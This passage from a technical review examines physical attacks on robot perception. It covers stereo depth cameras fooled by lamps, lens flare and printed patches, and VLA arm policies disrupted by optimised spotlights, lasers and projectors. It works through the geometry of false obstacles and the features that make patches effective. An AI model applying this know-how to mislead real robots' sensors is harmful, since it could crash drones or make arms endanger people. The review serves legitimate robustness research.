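which gives Z = fB/d.

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 0.12 metres apart, fB is 84. A disparity of 8.4 pixels means the point is 10 metres away, and a disparity of 42 pixels means it is 2 metres away. If the software pairs a point 10 metres away with the wrong point in the other image and gets a disparity of 42 pixels, the robot detects an obstacle 2 metres ahead where there is none.

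The same matching error changes the calculated distance more at long range. If the disparity comes out three pixels too low, a point 10 metres away is calculated to be 15.6 metres away, while a point 2 metres away is calculated to be 2.15 metres away. As the disparity approaches zero, the calculated distance grows without limit, so an attacker who wants an object to vanish tries to bring its disparity close to zero.

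### How false matches arise

Once the two images are aligned, matching points lie on the same row. For each point in the left image, the software compares the surrounding pixels with candidates along that row in the right image. It gives each possible disparity a matching cost, which is low where the two places look alike. It also assumes that neighbouring points usually have similar disparities, which helps on blank or noisy surfaces. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence in neural stereo models, which extract features, compute matching costs, smooth them and then choose a disparity.

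Repeated texture undermines the comparison because several places on the row look alike. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns),

where C is the matching cost at point x, s is the width of one repeat in pixels, and n is any whole number. Suppose a striped board stands 2 metres from the example camera and its stripes repeat every 10 pixels. The correct disparity is 42, but 32, 22, 12 and 2 match almost as well, and they correspond to distances of 2.6, 3.8, 7 and 42 metres. Only the edges of the board and small differences between the stripes show which is right.

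A printed pattern has to exploit this kind of ambiguity, because both cameras see the same print and the correct match is always available. Many digital attacks avoid this constraint by altering the left and right images separately, which no printed object could do. Light can also affect the two images differently, because a lamp may shine more strongly into one lens than the other.

A mark on one lens also makes the images differ. He and colleagues found that scratched covers shifted the distances predicted from a single camera. They also tested a scratched cover on one camera of an Intel RealSense stereo pair. Without the cover, the pair measured one region at close to its true distance. With it, the region appeared as a solid false surface much nearer the camera. This was a single before-and-after comparison, but it shows that a clean second view does not always correct a fault in the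 first.

Bright light can also add things to the images that are not in the room. When a lamp shines into a camera, some of its light bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands on the sensor as a coloured blob, called lens flare. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that even coated lenses produced a green blob on the opposite side of the image centre from the lamp.

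The attack aims one lamp at each camera of the pair, so that a different lamp looks brighter in each image. Suppose the lamps are 10 metres from the example camera, where their true disparity is 8.4 pixels, and appear 33.6 pixels apart in each image. If the software matches the brightest spots, it pairs the right-hand lamp in the left image with the left-hand lamp in the right image. The disparity is then 33.6 + 8.4 = 42 pixels, and the robot detects an obstacle 2 metres away.

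The flares can cause a similar error. Because their positions are reversed, a false match between the flares of different lamps has a disparity of 33.6 − 8.4 = 25.2 pixels, which gives a distance of 3.3 metres. In this simple geometry, a single lamp's flares would have a disparity of −8.4 pixels, which does not correspond to any point in front of the cameras.

### Sensors that send out their own light

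A structured-light sensor replaces one of the two cameras with a projector, usually infrared, that casts a known pattern on the scene. The remaining camera records how far each part of the pattern has shifted, and the distance again follows from Z = fB/d. Some stereo cameras, including the RealSense models in these tests, keep both cameras and use an infrared projector to add texture to blank surfaces.

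A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to reach an object and return. If the round trip takes time t and c is the speed of light, the distance is

Z = ct/2.

Light returns from an object 10 metres away after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Some sensors time individual pulses, while others send out light that varies in a regular cycle and measure how far the returning cycle lags behind.

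Both kinds of sensor have to distinguish their own light from other light. Strong sunlight or an infrared lamp can saturate a pixel, and the sensor then usually reports no distance there, leaving a hole in the depth image. Many sensors have a filter that blocks most visible light, so a lamp that disturbs a colour camera may have little effect on them.

An attacker may also be able to hide the signal without saturating the sensor. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes such an attack on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A rapid stream of injected pulses masks the real echo, and the point disappears from the sensor's map of the scene. Time-of-flight depth cameras work on the same principle, but this example does not show how well the attack would work on them.

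### False obstacles in front of a drone

DoubleStar was the first full demonstration of a light attack on stereo obstacle avoidance. Zhou and colleagues used it to make a DJI drone and two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense, detect obstacles that were not there. The attack was black-box and did not require the cameras' images.

For the drone, a false obstacle counted as a success if it appeared less than 6 metres away, near enough to trigger the avoidance system. At night this worked with the lamps up to 13 metres from the drone. With the lamps at 14 and 15 metres, the false distances were 10.5 metres or more, too far to count. By day, the longest successful range was 8 metres in the table of results, although the text also gives 7. The ZED showed false obstacles by day with lamps up to 11 metres away. In one test on the RealSense, lamps 10 metres away produced a false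 obstacle at about half a metre.

Zhou and colleagues report these ranges but not the percentage of attempts that succeeded. They tried each lamp arrangement three times per experiment, and even three successes in three tries would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

The attack was weaker by day, partly because sunlight makes the background clearer, which gives the software more correct matches. The bright beams also make automatic exposure darken the image, which can hide the fainter flares. On the drone, false matches between flares usually failed by day, but false matches between the lamps themselves still worked.

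The daytime tests took place at about 4,000 lux, less than a tenth of direct sunlight, and Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger light can defeat the attack. Liu and colleagues write that DoubleStar works reliably only in low light. That claim is stronger than the daytime results support, though those results do not show that the attack would work in full sun.

At night, the attack could work even with the lamp outside the cameras' view. The drone's cameras covered 30 degrees to either side, but at distances of 3 to 6 metres the attack worked from about 45 degrees, because the light still entered the lenses and produced flares. Software that looked only for a bright lamp in the image would miss such an attack.

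The geometric formula predicted some false distances much better than others. For one arrangement at night, the drone's readings stayed within half a metre of the prediction at every distance where the attack worked. For another arrangement, the formula predicted an obstacle about 1 metre away when the lamps were 4 to 8 metres from the drone, but the drone reported 10.5 metres or more. An attacker could therefore create a false obstacle more easily than choose exactly where it appeared.

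In flight, a false obstacle stopped the drone even while the pilot pushed the control forward, because the avoidance system overrides the pilot. When the drone was following a person in an automatic mode, lights about 7 metres away made it drift off course, and moving the lights made it shake from side to side. It flew at 1 metre per second and a height of 2 to 3 metres. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack is likely to fail against a faster or higher drone, because the attacker has to keep the lights aimed at its cameras.

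None of these flights ended in a collision caused by hiding a real obstacle. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated such a collision only in simulation, by changing the distance readings before they reached the drone's control software. Their physical tests provide strong evidence that an attack can stop or divert a drone, but only weak evidence that it can make the drone fly into something.

The researchers also ran photographs of the real attack through three neural stereo models. A false match between lamps misled all three, and a false match between flares misled two. In the third, AANet, the flares disappeared from the depth map, perhaps because the model smoothed them away. False obstacles still appeared on the RealSense when its infrared projector was on, probably because the lamps washed out the projected pattern.

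### Printed patterns that make a surface vanish

A printed patch can stay in place without an operator, whereas a lamp has to keep shining into the cameras. Xing and colleagues designed a patch to make a nearby surface look far away. They started with the repeated texture described above, but repetition alone had almost no effect inside a small patch. When the patch was 7 metres away, the stereo model RAFT-Stereo estimated its distance as 7.1 metres.

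Adding gaps between the repeats had a much larger effect. The prediction was 7.2 metres with horizontal gaps, 12.7 with vertical gaps, and 14.1 with a grid of both. Xing and colleagues attribute the change to more ambiguous matching. However, the plain grid worked poorly at close range, where a robot has the least time to correct a mistake, and its effect varied with the width of the gaps.

They therefore used optimisation to design the pattern for a patch 5 metres away. One version kept a fixed grid and optimised only the texture between the lines. The full method, DepthVanish, also optimised the gaps. It pushed each part of the pattern towards black or white and penalised speckle, which produced crisp shapes that survive printing better than fine noise. Both versions were white-box attacks.

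Xing and colleagues tested the patches digitally on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The table gives the share of patch pixels that three stereo models placed much farther away than they were. The first row is for a pattern from earlier work on digital attacks, cut down to a patch.

| Patch | PSMNet | DeepPruner | STTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier repeating pattern | 6.2% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
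| Optimised texture, fixed grid | 3.4% | 55.4% | 5.2% |
| DepthVanish | 55.3% | 97.1% | 92.4% |

The fixed grid's figures are low partly because a pixel counts as vanished only if its disparity is close to zero. On STTR, the grid's average disparity error was 45 pixels, but few pixels met that standard. DepthVanish raised the average error to 69 pixels. KITTI's cameras are 0.54 metres apart and have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so the correct disparity at 5 metres is about 78 pixels. If every error lowered the disparity, an error of 69 pixels would leave about 9, which would put the patch more than 40 metres away.

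Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with earlier work favours DepthVanish, because the older pattern was meant to cover the whole image. The comparison still shows that a pattern can work as noise over a whole image but fail as a patch.

For the first physical test, the researchers printed the patches and photographed them with a phone, moving it sideways between the two pictures. Stereo models placed the patches too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. Changes in light and imprecise phone positions may explain the difference.

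The second test used an Intel RealSense D435i, a more realistic target because both of its cameras take their pictures at the same time. Patches designed against five models on KITTI all disrupted the camera's depth map without adaptation, even when the researchers turned them to different angles. A printed version of the earlier repeating pattern failed.

This is good evidence that the patches transfer to a real depth camera, but the size of the effect is unknown. Xing and colleagues show the RealSense results only as pictures and give no errors in metres or success rate. The older pattern's failure shows that repetition alone is not enough. A printed grid with no optimised texture would have been a better control, because the digital tests had shown that gaps alone could double the predicted distance.

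Making an object appear infinitely far away also leaves a visible, object-shaped hole in the depth map. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, tried to avoid this with camouflage for a whole car. Their optimisation divides the car into upper and lower parts and shifts the estimated depth of each towards that of the background beside it, so that the lower part blends into the nearby road and the upper part into the more distant scene.

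They rendered the car separately from each camera's real position, so that the two images were geometrically consistent. In digital tests on five stereo models, a measure of how much the car stood out from its background was 0.57 to 0.79 without the camouflage and 0.06 to 0.08 with it. With a random texture, it was 0.58 to 0.79. Unlike the RealSense test, this comparison shows that the optimised design caused the effect.

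### Searching for patterns instead of pixels

Liu and colleagues questioned whether optimising individual pixels was the right approach. They first made white-box patches against each of the four steps of stereo matching and tested them on nine models. The patches worked well on the models used to design them but rarely on others. When a patch designed on one model was tested on another, it caused errors on less than a tenth of its area in 85% to 100% of the 72 pairings, depending on the step attacked.

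Their alternative, PatchHunter, chooses from about 44,000 combinations of simple features, such as shape, colour, texture, repetition, blur and cut-out holes. A reinforcement learning program picks a combination, pastes the resulting patch into stereo images, and receives a higher score if the model makes more errors. Over 800 rounds, it learns to pick more harmful combinations. The search is black-box, meaning it needs the model's outputs but not access to its internals.

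The main measure, D1-all, is the share of patch pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels or 5%, whichever is larger. It ranged from 62% to 90% across the nine models on KITTI images not used in the search, and from 41% to 76% in the driving simulator CARLA. When Liu and colleagues tested patterns made for one model on another using KITTI, every pairing produced errors on at least a tenth of the patch, and 60% of pairings did so on more than half.

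The researchers conclude that dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges are the features that matter. Holes break the assumption that neighbouring points have similar disparities, and repeated blocks with sharp edges create several convincing matches. They say that all the patterns they found share these features, but only five of the nine they list have all three. Changing any one of the features did weaken the patches on the three models selected for that test.

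For the physical tests, Liu and colleagues mounted stereo cameras on an unmanned ground vehicle and drove it towards two printed patches of about one square metre each. One patch had the three features, and the other was made by pixel optimisation strengthened with repeated blocks. They collected about 144 image pairs per test, then swapped the patches' positions and repeated the test. The table gives the share of patch pixels with wrong disparities for two recent stereo models.

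| Condition | PatchHunter pattern | Pixel-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 metres away | 90.7% | 44.3% |
| 4 to 6 metres away | 67.2% | 7.2% |
| 6 to 8 metres away | 37.3% | 3.9% |
| 8 to 10 metres away | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Shadow | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary daylight | 70.2% | 20.8% |
| Direct noon sun | 40.7% | 3.0% |

The pattern did better in every condition, including direct sun, where light attacks work poorly. It produced errors on more than half of the patch when turned 45 degrees. Four different textures gave results between 60% and 74%, so the exact design mattered less than the general structure.

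These percentages measure how much of the patch was wrong, but not how many metres off it was. For the example camera, a three-pixel error counts the same whether it puts an object at 2.15 metres instead of 2 or at 15.6 metres instead of 10. The pattern's highest score came at 2 to 4 metres, where an error can be large enough to count but too small to affect a robot's driving.

The vehicle also had no independent depth sensor, so the researchers obtained reference distances by painting over the patches in the recorded images with plain, distinctive colours and running the same stereo models again. This isolates the effect of the pattern but assumes that the models measure the recoloured patches correctly. The false distances did not control the vehicle during the tests, so the results do not show whether it would have braked or hit something.

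The experiments did not include an everyday lattice, such as a fence or metal grille, for comparison. The insensitivity to texture suggests that some ordinary objects might cause similar errors. If so, the results would reveal a serious weakness in stereo vision, but the attacker's design would matter less than the comparison with a pixel-optimised patch implies.

### Robots that steer by depth images

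The DJI drone in the DoubleStar tests stopped or turned when an obstacle came within a set distance. Other robots use a learned visuomotor policy, in which a neural network converts a depth image into a speed and direction. Each pixel in a depth image holds a distance instead of a colour. The network's response to false depth is harder to predict because it has no explicit rule about obstacles.

Researchers can simulate a light or occlusion patch for such a controller by overwriting a block of the depth image:

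Z' = (1 − m) ⊙ Z + m ⊙ v.

This is the earlier patch formula with a depth image Z in place of the colour image. The value v represents a particular kind of sensor fault.

| Value in the block | Physical fault it could represent | Possible reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Saturated sensor or covered lens | Depends on how the software handles gaps |
| Near | False match caused by lamps | Stopping or turning away |
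| Far | Printed pattern that makes a surface vanish | Continuing towards a real obstacle |

The block may poorly imitate what a real sensor returns. For example, some software stores missing values as zero, some stores them as the maximum range, and some fills them in from neighbouring pixels. A controller that receives zeros may react as though an object were touching the lens. It could then fail because of how the test encoded missing data, whether or not a lamp would cause the same failure.

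Real errors also rarely have straight edges or one constant value. The sensor's software may smooth away a small fault, as AANet seems to have done with the flares, or spread it over neighbouring surfaces. Saturation changes with exposure, the angle of the light and the material it falls on. A controller might fail on a fixed block, which stays the same from frame to frame, but recover from a flickering fault, or the reverse.

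A real fault also changes as the robot moves. In the worked DoubleStar example, the false obstacle always appears at a fifth of the lamps' distance. When the drone is 10 metres from the lamps, the obstacle appears 2 metres away, and at 5 metres it appears 1 metre away. A simulated block fixed at 2 metres from the drone would not reproduce this change, which might affect whether the drone stops or turns.

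There is little direct evidence on learned controllers. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) attacked a simulated drone that flew through an obstacle course using a depth image and the distance and direction of its goal. The attack altered the depth image for five consecutive steps, starting at a random time. The share of runs in which the drone completed the course fell from 97% to 35%.

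This attack used additive noise and white-box access, not a patch. The depth image covered distances up to 100 metres on a scale of 0 to 255, so each step was about 39 centimetres. Noise of just one step could make one pixel appear 39 centimetres closer and its neighbour 39 centimetres farther away, which no lamp or printed pattern could do.

The simulated depth was also cleaner than the output of many real cameras. Hickling and colleagues built each image from simulated lidar points and filled the gaps by interpolation, so the controller never received missing values. The 97% baseline included an extra layer that pushed the drone away from obstacles whose positions were already known. Without that layer, the drone completed only 80% of runs even when it wasn't attacked. The experiment shows that false depth can make a learned controller fail, but it gives little indication of how often a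 physical attack would succeed.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, a 2024 study of four-legged robots, is only indirectly relevant. In it, a learned attacker made a simulated robot fall by pushing its body. The controller in that example had no vision, so the result doesn't show how false depth affects legged robots.

In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), researchers placed boxes in the workspace of a real robot arm that planned its movements using a colour and depth camera. A single box could force the arm onto a narrow, awkward path. False obstacles might have the same effect, but these boxes were real and the camera measured them correctly.

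Among these studies, only DoubleStar created false depth with a physical attack and measured how a moving robot reacted. The printed patches misled real cameras or models running on real photographs, but no robot acted on the result. Hickling and colleagues measured a robot's behaviour, but both the robot and the attack were simulated. No experiment here tested a learned controller with false depth from a real lamp, lens mark or printed pattern.

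A physical test would also need a careful baseline, because a depth camera can make a robot stop even when no one is attacking it. *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board* (2026) describes a small car that was driven by hand through a sunlit park, with the recording later replayed through its planning software. Using distances from a RealSense camera, the planner would have stopped the car in 83% of frames. Most of the points it flagged as obstacles were on the surface of the grass, within 5 centimetres of the estimated ground level. If that car had stopped in front of a lamp, the stop would have been weak evidence that the lamp caused it.

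## What does changed lighting do to robots controlled directly from images?

Researchers have tested learned controllers that use colour images, rather than depth images, under real lamps. The most detailed tests are by Watanabe and colleagues, whose spotlight made a small robot arm fail all 40 trials of a simple task. Simulated trials of their method, FLARE, give more evidence about the cause of the failures than the trials on the arm do.

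### Searching for the worst lamp

FLARE uses six numbers to describe a lamp: the hue, saturation and value of its colour, its intensity, its height above the table and the angle at which its beam cuts off. The lamp stays at the same horizontal position and always points at the centre of the workspace.

For each simulated trial, the method compares the gripper's path under the lamp with its path in normal light and calculates

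L = (1/S) Σ ‖P_t − P'_t‖ + λ₁‖P_T − P'_T‖ + λ₂F.

P_t is the gripper's position at step t in normal light, and P'_t is its position at the same step under the lamp. The sum divided by the number of steps S is the average deviation. The middle term is the deviation at the final step T, and F is 1 if the robot fails the task and 0 if it succeeds. The search looks for the lamp with the highest average L over many trials.

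The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms in the search. If the simulator measures distance in metres, as is usual, one failure counts as much as a final error of 2.5 metres. The search therefore favours lamps that cause more failures, and uses distance mainly to rank lamps that already make nearly every trial fail. The exact formula mattered little. When Watanabe and colleagues removed any one of the three terms, the success rate was still 0%, and the largest deviation shrank by less than a centimetre.

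The search is black-box, so it relies on trying lamp settings and observing the robot's behavior. After an initial batch of random settings, it separates the high scorers from the rest and estimates how each group is spread over the six parameters. It then tries a setting that looks typical of the high scorers and untypical of the others. The full search covered 300 lamp settings and took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card, depending on task length.

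### How much damage does any strange light do?

The main target was SmolVLA, a small VLA model with public weights. Watanabe and colleagues trained it on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and ran 500 trials for each entry in the table. LIBERO-Spatial varies the objects' positions, LIBERO-Object varies the objects the robot must handle, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks. For the random control, they used a new random spotlight in each trial. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the total loss random light caused.

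| Task suite | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight | Share of loss under random light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 81% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 91% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 62% |

Unfamiliar light caused most of the loss, even without optimisation. An attacker who picked one lamp blindly could expect the robot to succeed in only 8% to 22% of trials. Watanabe and colleagues therefore attribute the problem more to poor generalisation than to a flaw that takes an expert to exploit. They cite earlier tests in which four leading models, which had all scored at least 90% on LIBERO, fell to nearly 0% after small changes to the task or to the objects' positions.

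SmolVLA's training makes this result less surprising. The simulator rendered no shadows or reflections during training, but it rendered both in every test, including the one in normal light. The undefended model was also never trained on images with altered colour or brightness. The random spotlights could be any colour, so many of them probably looked nothing like an ordinary desk lamp.

Optimising the light made the failures larger. The average deviation was 12 to 19 cm under random light and 22 to 36 cm under the optimised lamp. The largest deviation, 115.5 cm, occurred on LIBERO-10, where random light produced at most 61.6 cm. The 115.5 cm figure is the peak of the worst of roughly 290 trials, and the average trial peaked at 83.8 cm.

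Watanabe and colleagues treat the largest deviation as a sign of collision risk and write that the lamp drove the arm far outside its intended range. The measure cannot quite establish that, because it compares the arm's position with its position at the same moment in the normal run. An arm that froze near its starting point would also show a large deviation as the normal run continued.

An optimised lamp also reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a larger model with seven billion parameters, from 84.0% to 1.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, from 64.8% to 11.2% on LIBERO-Object, and from 54.8% to 10.4% on LIBERO-10. The researchers ran no random control for OpenVLA. They also did not report whether they searched for a new lamp or reused the one they had found for SmolVLA, so it is unclear whether these results are evidence that light attacks transfer between models.

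Random light did much less harm in a similar set of simulations by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*. They describe a light by its position (x, y), its spread σ and its intensity I, so that the light reaching a point z is

L(z) = I · exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²).

The brightness is greatest at the centre and fades smoothly outwards. An evolution strategy, like the one Kusakabe and colleagues used with their projector, searches for harmful values. The score is higher when movement commands point in a different direction from the normal ones, with a large bonus when the task fails. The table gives average success rates over four LIBERO suites, converted from the published failure rates.

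| Model | Normal light | Random light | Optimised light | Share of loss under random light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 62% | 37% | 37% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 74% | 52% | 49% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 87.5% | 65.5% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 95% | 88% | 13% |

Here the search accounts for more than half of the loss on every model. One likely reason is that these lights were milder. They had no colour setting, and Liu and colleagues excluded lights that would completely over- or underexpose the image. If so, the finding that almost any strange light works as an attack applies to strong coloured spotlights, not to lighting changes in general.

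Both studies tested OpenVLA, so their results can be roughly compared. On LIBERO-Spatial, it succeeded in 45% of trials under the worst light in *Eva-VLA* and 1.6% under the FLARE lamp. On the long tasks, the results were almost the same, at 11% and 10.4%. The baselines also differed, with normal-light success on LIBERO-Object at 88.4% in *Eva-VLA* and 64.8% in the FLARE tests, perhaps because shadows and reflections in the FLARE tests already caused some failures without the lamp.

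The effect of changed lighting depends as much on the model as on the light. Under the worst lighting that the search found, the success rate of π0.5, a VLA model with broader training, fell by only 8 percentage points, while that of OpenVLA-OFT, which was almost as good in normal light, fell by 43. Success in normal light is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will work under different lighting.

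### Coloured lamps on real arms

For their physical trials, Watanabe and colleagues limited the lamp to red, green or blue, searched for several candidates in simulation, and kept the one that worked best on the real arm. They tested two undefended models. One task was to put a red ball in a bin. The others required the arm to pick the ball named in the instruction from two that differed only in colour.

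| Model and task | Trials per condition | Normal light | Coloured lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, red ball into bin | 40 | 67.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, red or blue ball | 80 | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, red or pink ball | 40 | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| π0.5, red ball into bin | 40 | 77.5% | 25.0% |
| π0.5, red or blue ball | 80 | 47.5% | 18.8% |

These losses occurred with both models and are far too large to be due to chance. π0.5 lost more than half of its successes, although the milder simulated lights in *Eva-VLA* had barely affected a similar π0.5 model.

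Under the coloured lamp, SmolVLA failed 63 of the 80 trials, but the arm confused the red and blue balls in only 14 of them. In most of the other failures, it presumably didn't grasp or place any ball correctly. SmolVLA kept some of its ability on the colour task but lost all of it on the easier one, perhaps because it had trained on 240 demonstrations of the colour task and only 50 of the other.

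The physical trials had no random control and tested only lamps that the search had selected. Judging by the simulations, a lamp of almost any strong colour might have stopped the arm.

The closest substitute is a study with no attacker. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy on 200 demonstrations under white light, then changed the lighting around a real arm. The tasks were placing a plastic pear on a plate and a square nut on a peg, and each figure comes from 20 trials.

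| Lighting | Pear on plate | Nut on peg |
|---|---|---|
| White light, as in training | 60% | 85% |
| Dim | 50% | 55% |
| Strong light from one side | 0% | 0% |
| Blue highlight on part of the scene | 0% | 0% |
| Red, green or blue light | 0% | 0% |

All of these lights except the dim one reduced success to zero, even though nobody had searched for lights that would cause failures. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, but the pattern held in five kinds of light and on both tasks. A lamp doesn't need an unusual colour to do this, since the strong shadows cast by the light from the side had the same effect. In a common failure, the arm went straight to the plate or peg without picking anything up, as if repeating a remembered movement.

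The policy was much simpler than a VLA model, so these results do not show how SmolVLA would have performed under the same lights. They do make it more plausible that the FLARE lamp needed little optimisation to stop a real arm.

### Why a dark room may matter less than a red lamp

Dim light was the exception in those trials, and a separate experiment shows that a robot's camera images can change very little when the room gets darker. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) used the same family of low-cost arm as Watanabe and colleagues. Four policies, including SmolVLA and π0.5, had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each made ten attempts at about 519 lux, a typical office level, and ten at about 45 lux.

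The robots succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19, so the experiment rules out a collapse but not a modest decline. SmolVLA adds little evidence because it succeeded in only two of ten trials even in normal light.

The recorded video suggests why so little changed. The room became 11.5 times darker, a 91% loss of light, but the average pixel value fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Pixel values are not proportional to light, so Cowling also converted them to light levels, which had fallen by about 7% and 38%.

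Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, which most likely compensated for the low light. The dark-room images were even closer in colour to the training images than the normal-light images were. Cowling cautions that the policies may still be fragile in the dark, because none of them received a dark image. The low-light condition also replaced lamps with screened daylight, which changed the direction and colour of the light. The experiment did not include glare, hard shadows or light brighter than in training.

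Automatic exposure probably cannot cancel a coloured spotlight as it can cancel uniform dimming. In simplified form, automatic exposure multiplies the whole image by one number, and white balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by one number each. If every part of the room becomes 11.5 times darker, multiplying every pixel by 11.5 restores the image, apart from extra noise.

Suppose instead that a grey table reads (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and a red lamp lights half of it, raising that half to (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). Dividing all red values by four makes the lit half grey again but turns the unlit half a strong blue-green, (0.05, 0.2, 0.2). No set of multipliers can make both halves grey, because the lit half will always have four times as much red as the unlit half. If the whole room has only red light, the green and blue values are close to zero, and multiplying them recovers almost nothing.

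This account fits the evidence from the three real robot arms, but it is an inference. Watanabe and colleagues left the automatic functions on throughout, Cowling never locked the exposure, and Jin and colleagues did not compare camera settings. To test the account directly, researchers could shine the same coloured lamp on the same robot with fixed exposure and with automatic exposure.

*LEGS* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, compared fixed and automatic camera settings for one policy. The policy succeeded in 23 of 60 trials with fixed exposure and white balance and in 18 of 60 with automatic settings, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison concerned camera calibration and involved no attack, so it doesn't show how well the policy would perform under a spotlight with either setting.

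Simulators usually have no such camera in between, which may be one reason lighting does so much harm in some simulated tests. But in the *RoboLab* (2026) simulations, policies kept success rates of 90% to 100% on two basic tasks despite added shadows, shifts in colour temperature and 500-fold changes in intensity. Colour temperature only runs from yellowish to bluish white, so these lights were less extreme than a pure red lamp. Even so, the result shows that learned policies don't always fail when the light changes.

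Part of the difference may come from how a policy's vision network learned to process images. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares how policies trained only in standard light perform with dimmed lights and with an extra bulb that casts shadows over the workspace. The policy that used the paper's own visual pre-training method had the highest success rate in both conditions.

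### Lasers and projectors

A lamp changes how the scene looks, while a laser aimed at the camera can hide it completely. Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of interference on four VLA models: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and two models from the π0 family. They added their recordings of real laser and projector light to images from the LIBERO simulator at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which they call weak, medium and strong.

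Weak interference had almost no effect. A medium laser lowered OpenVLA's average success rate from 76.5% to 52.5%, but the other three models lost less than 3 percentage points. The table shows averages over four LIBERO suites at the strong setting, calculated from the published results, and the results of trials on a real arm.

| Model | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, laser | Simulation, projection | Real arm, no attack | Real arm, laser | Real arm, projection |
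|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% | 39.3% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 47.6% | 93.3% | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 52.8% | 91.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 61.3% | 84.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated conclusions as strongly aligned, but this is hard to accept for projection. The strongest projection barely affected three of the four models in simulation, but on the real arm it reduced the same three from 28 successes in 30 trials to 2. Flickering lasers that add coloured stripes to the image gave a similar mismatch. Under the strongest stripes, the same three models averaged at least 76% success in simulation but succeeded in only 3 of 30 trials on the real arm, all with π0.

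With only ten trials, noise could easily explain a change from six successes to three, but not one from ten to none. Cowling once ran the same ten trials twice by mistake. The policy succeeded seven times in both runs, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as chance would give.

The overlay may explain much of the mismatch. The researchers recorded the projections on a white background, so the overlay doesn't account for the colours of the blocks and gripper. It also omits automatic exposure. Simulated tasks may also be easier to complete with a partly obscured view. Lu and colleagues suggest that the π0 models had memorised which movements go with which scene and instruction, and π0-fast did complete 61% of simulated tasks under a laser that made it fail every real one.

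On the real arm, the attacks made the gripper open and drop objects, collide with its surroundings, grasp the wrong item or move erratically. A laser that saturates the sensor leaves the policy with almost no usable visual information, and any policy without a rule for stopping will still produce some movement, so none of these failures required a carefully designed image. The trials did not compare projection with plain white light, so they don't show whether the projected picture mattered or only its brightness.

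### Lighting-like changes in a surgical video stream

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested changes that resemble altered lighting but involve no light. They ran 620 trials with a real surgical research robot, which worked on artificial tissue, either removing pieces of foam that stood in for dead tissue or passing a needle through a wound. Three kinds of learned policy controlled the robot: ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.

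The hypothetical attacker intercepts the video as it crosses the network and alters each frame before the policy receives it. The attacker also has white-box access to the policy, including its weights and, for some attacks, its training data. The robot and its movements were real, but the lighting in the room never changed. The attack is therefore not physically realisable in the sense used here, and its success rates cannot be compared with those of an attack that uses a lamp.

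Two of the three attack methods add faint noise. One uses a single fixed pattern, and the other computes a new pattern for every frame. The third trains a small network to produce a change Δ that looks like a shift in lighting. Its loss is

L = L_attack + λ‖i + Δ − T(i)‖².

L_attack is low when the altered image i + Δ pushes the policy's action in the harmful direction. T(i) is the original frame i with only its brightness, contrast or gamma adjusted to match the altered frame as closely as possible. (Gamma changes mid-tones more than black or white.) The second term penalises changes that such an adjustment could not produce but does not forbid them, so the altered frames may still contain detail that no lamp could create. The network also produces a new change for each frame, within 20 milliseconds, while the FLARE lamp keeps one setting for the whole task.

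Across the three policies and two tasks, the robot succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with clean video, 40 of 60 with faint random noise, and none of 60 when the attacker used lighting-like changes to disrupt the task. The random noise is a poor control for this attack because the lighting-like changes altered the picture more in most cases, and the study did not test random shifts in brightness or contrast. Some of the failures might have occurred under any equally large shift, so it is unclear whether this result really differs from FLARE's, where random light caused most of the loss.

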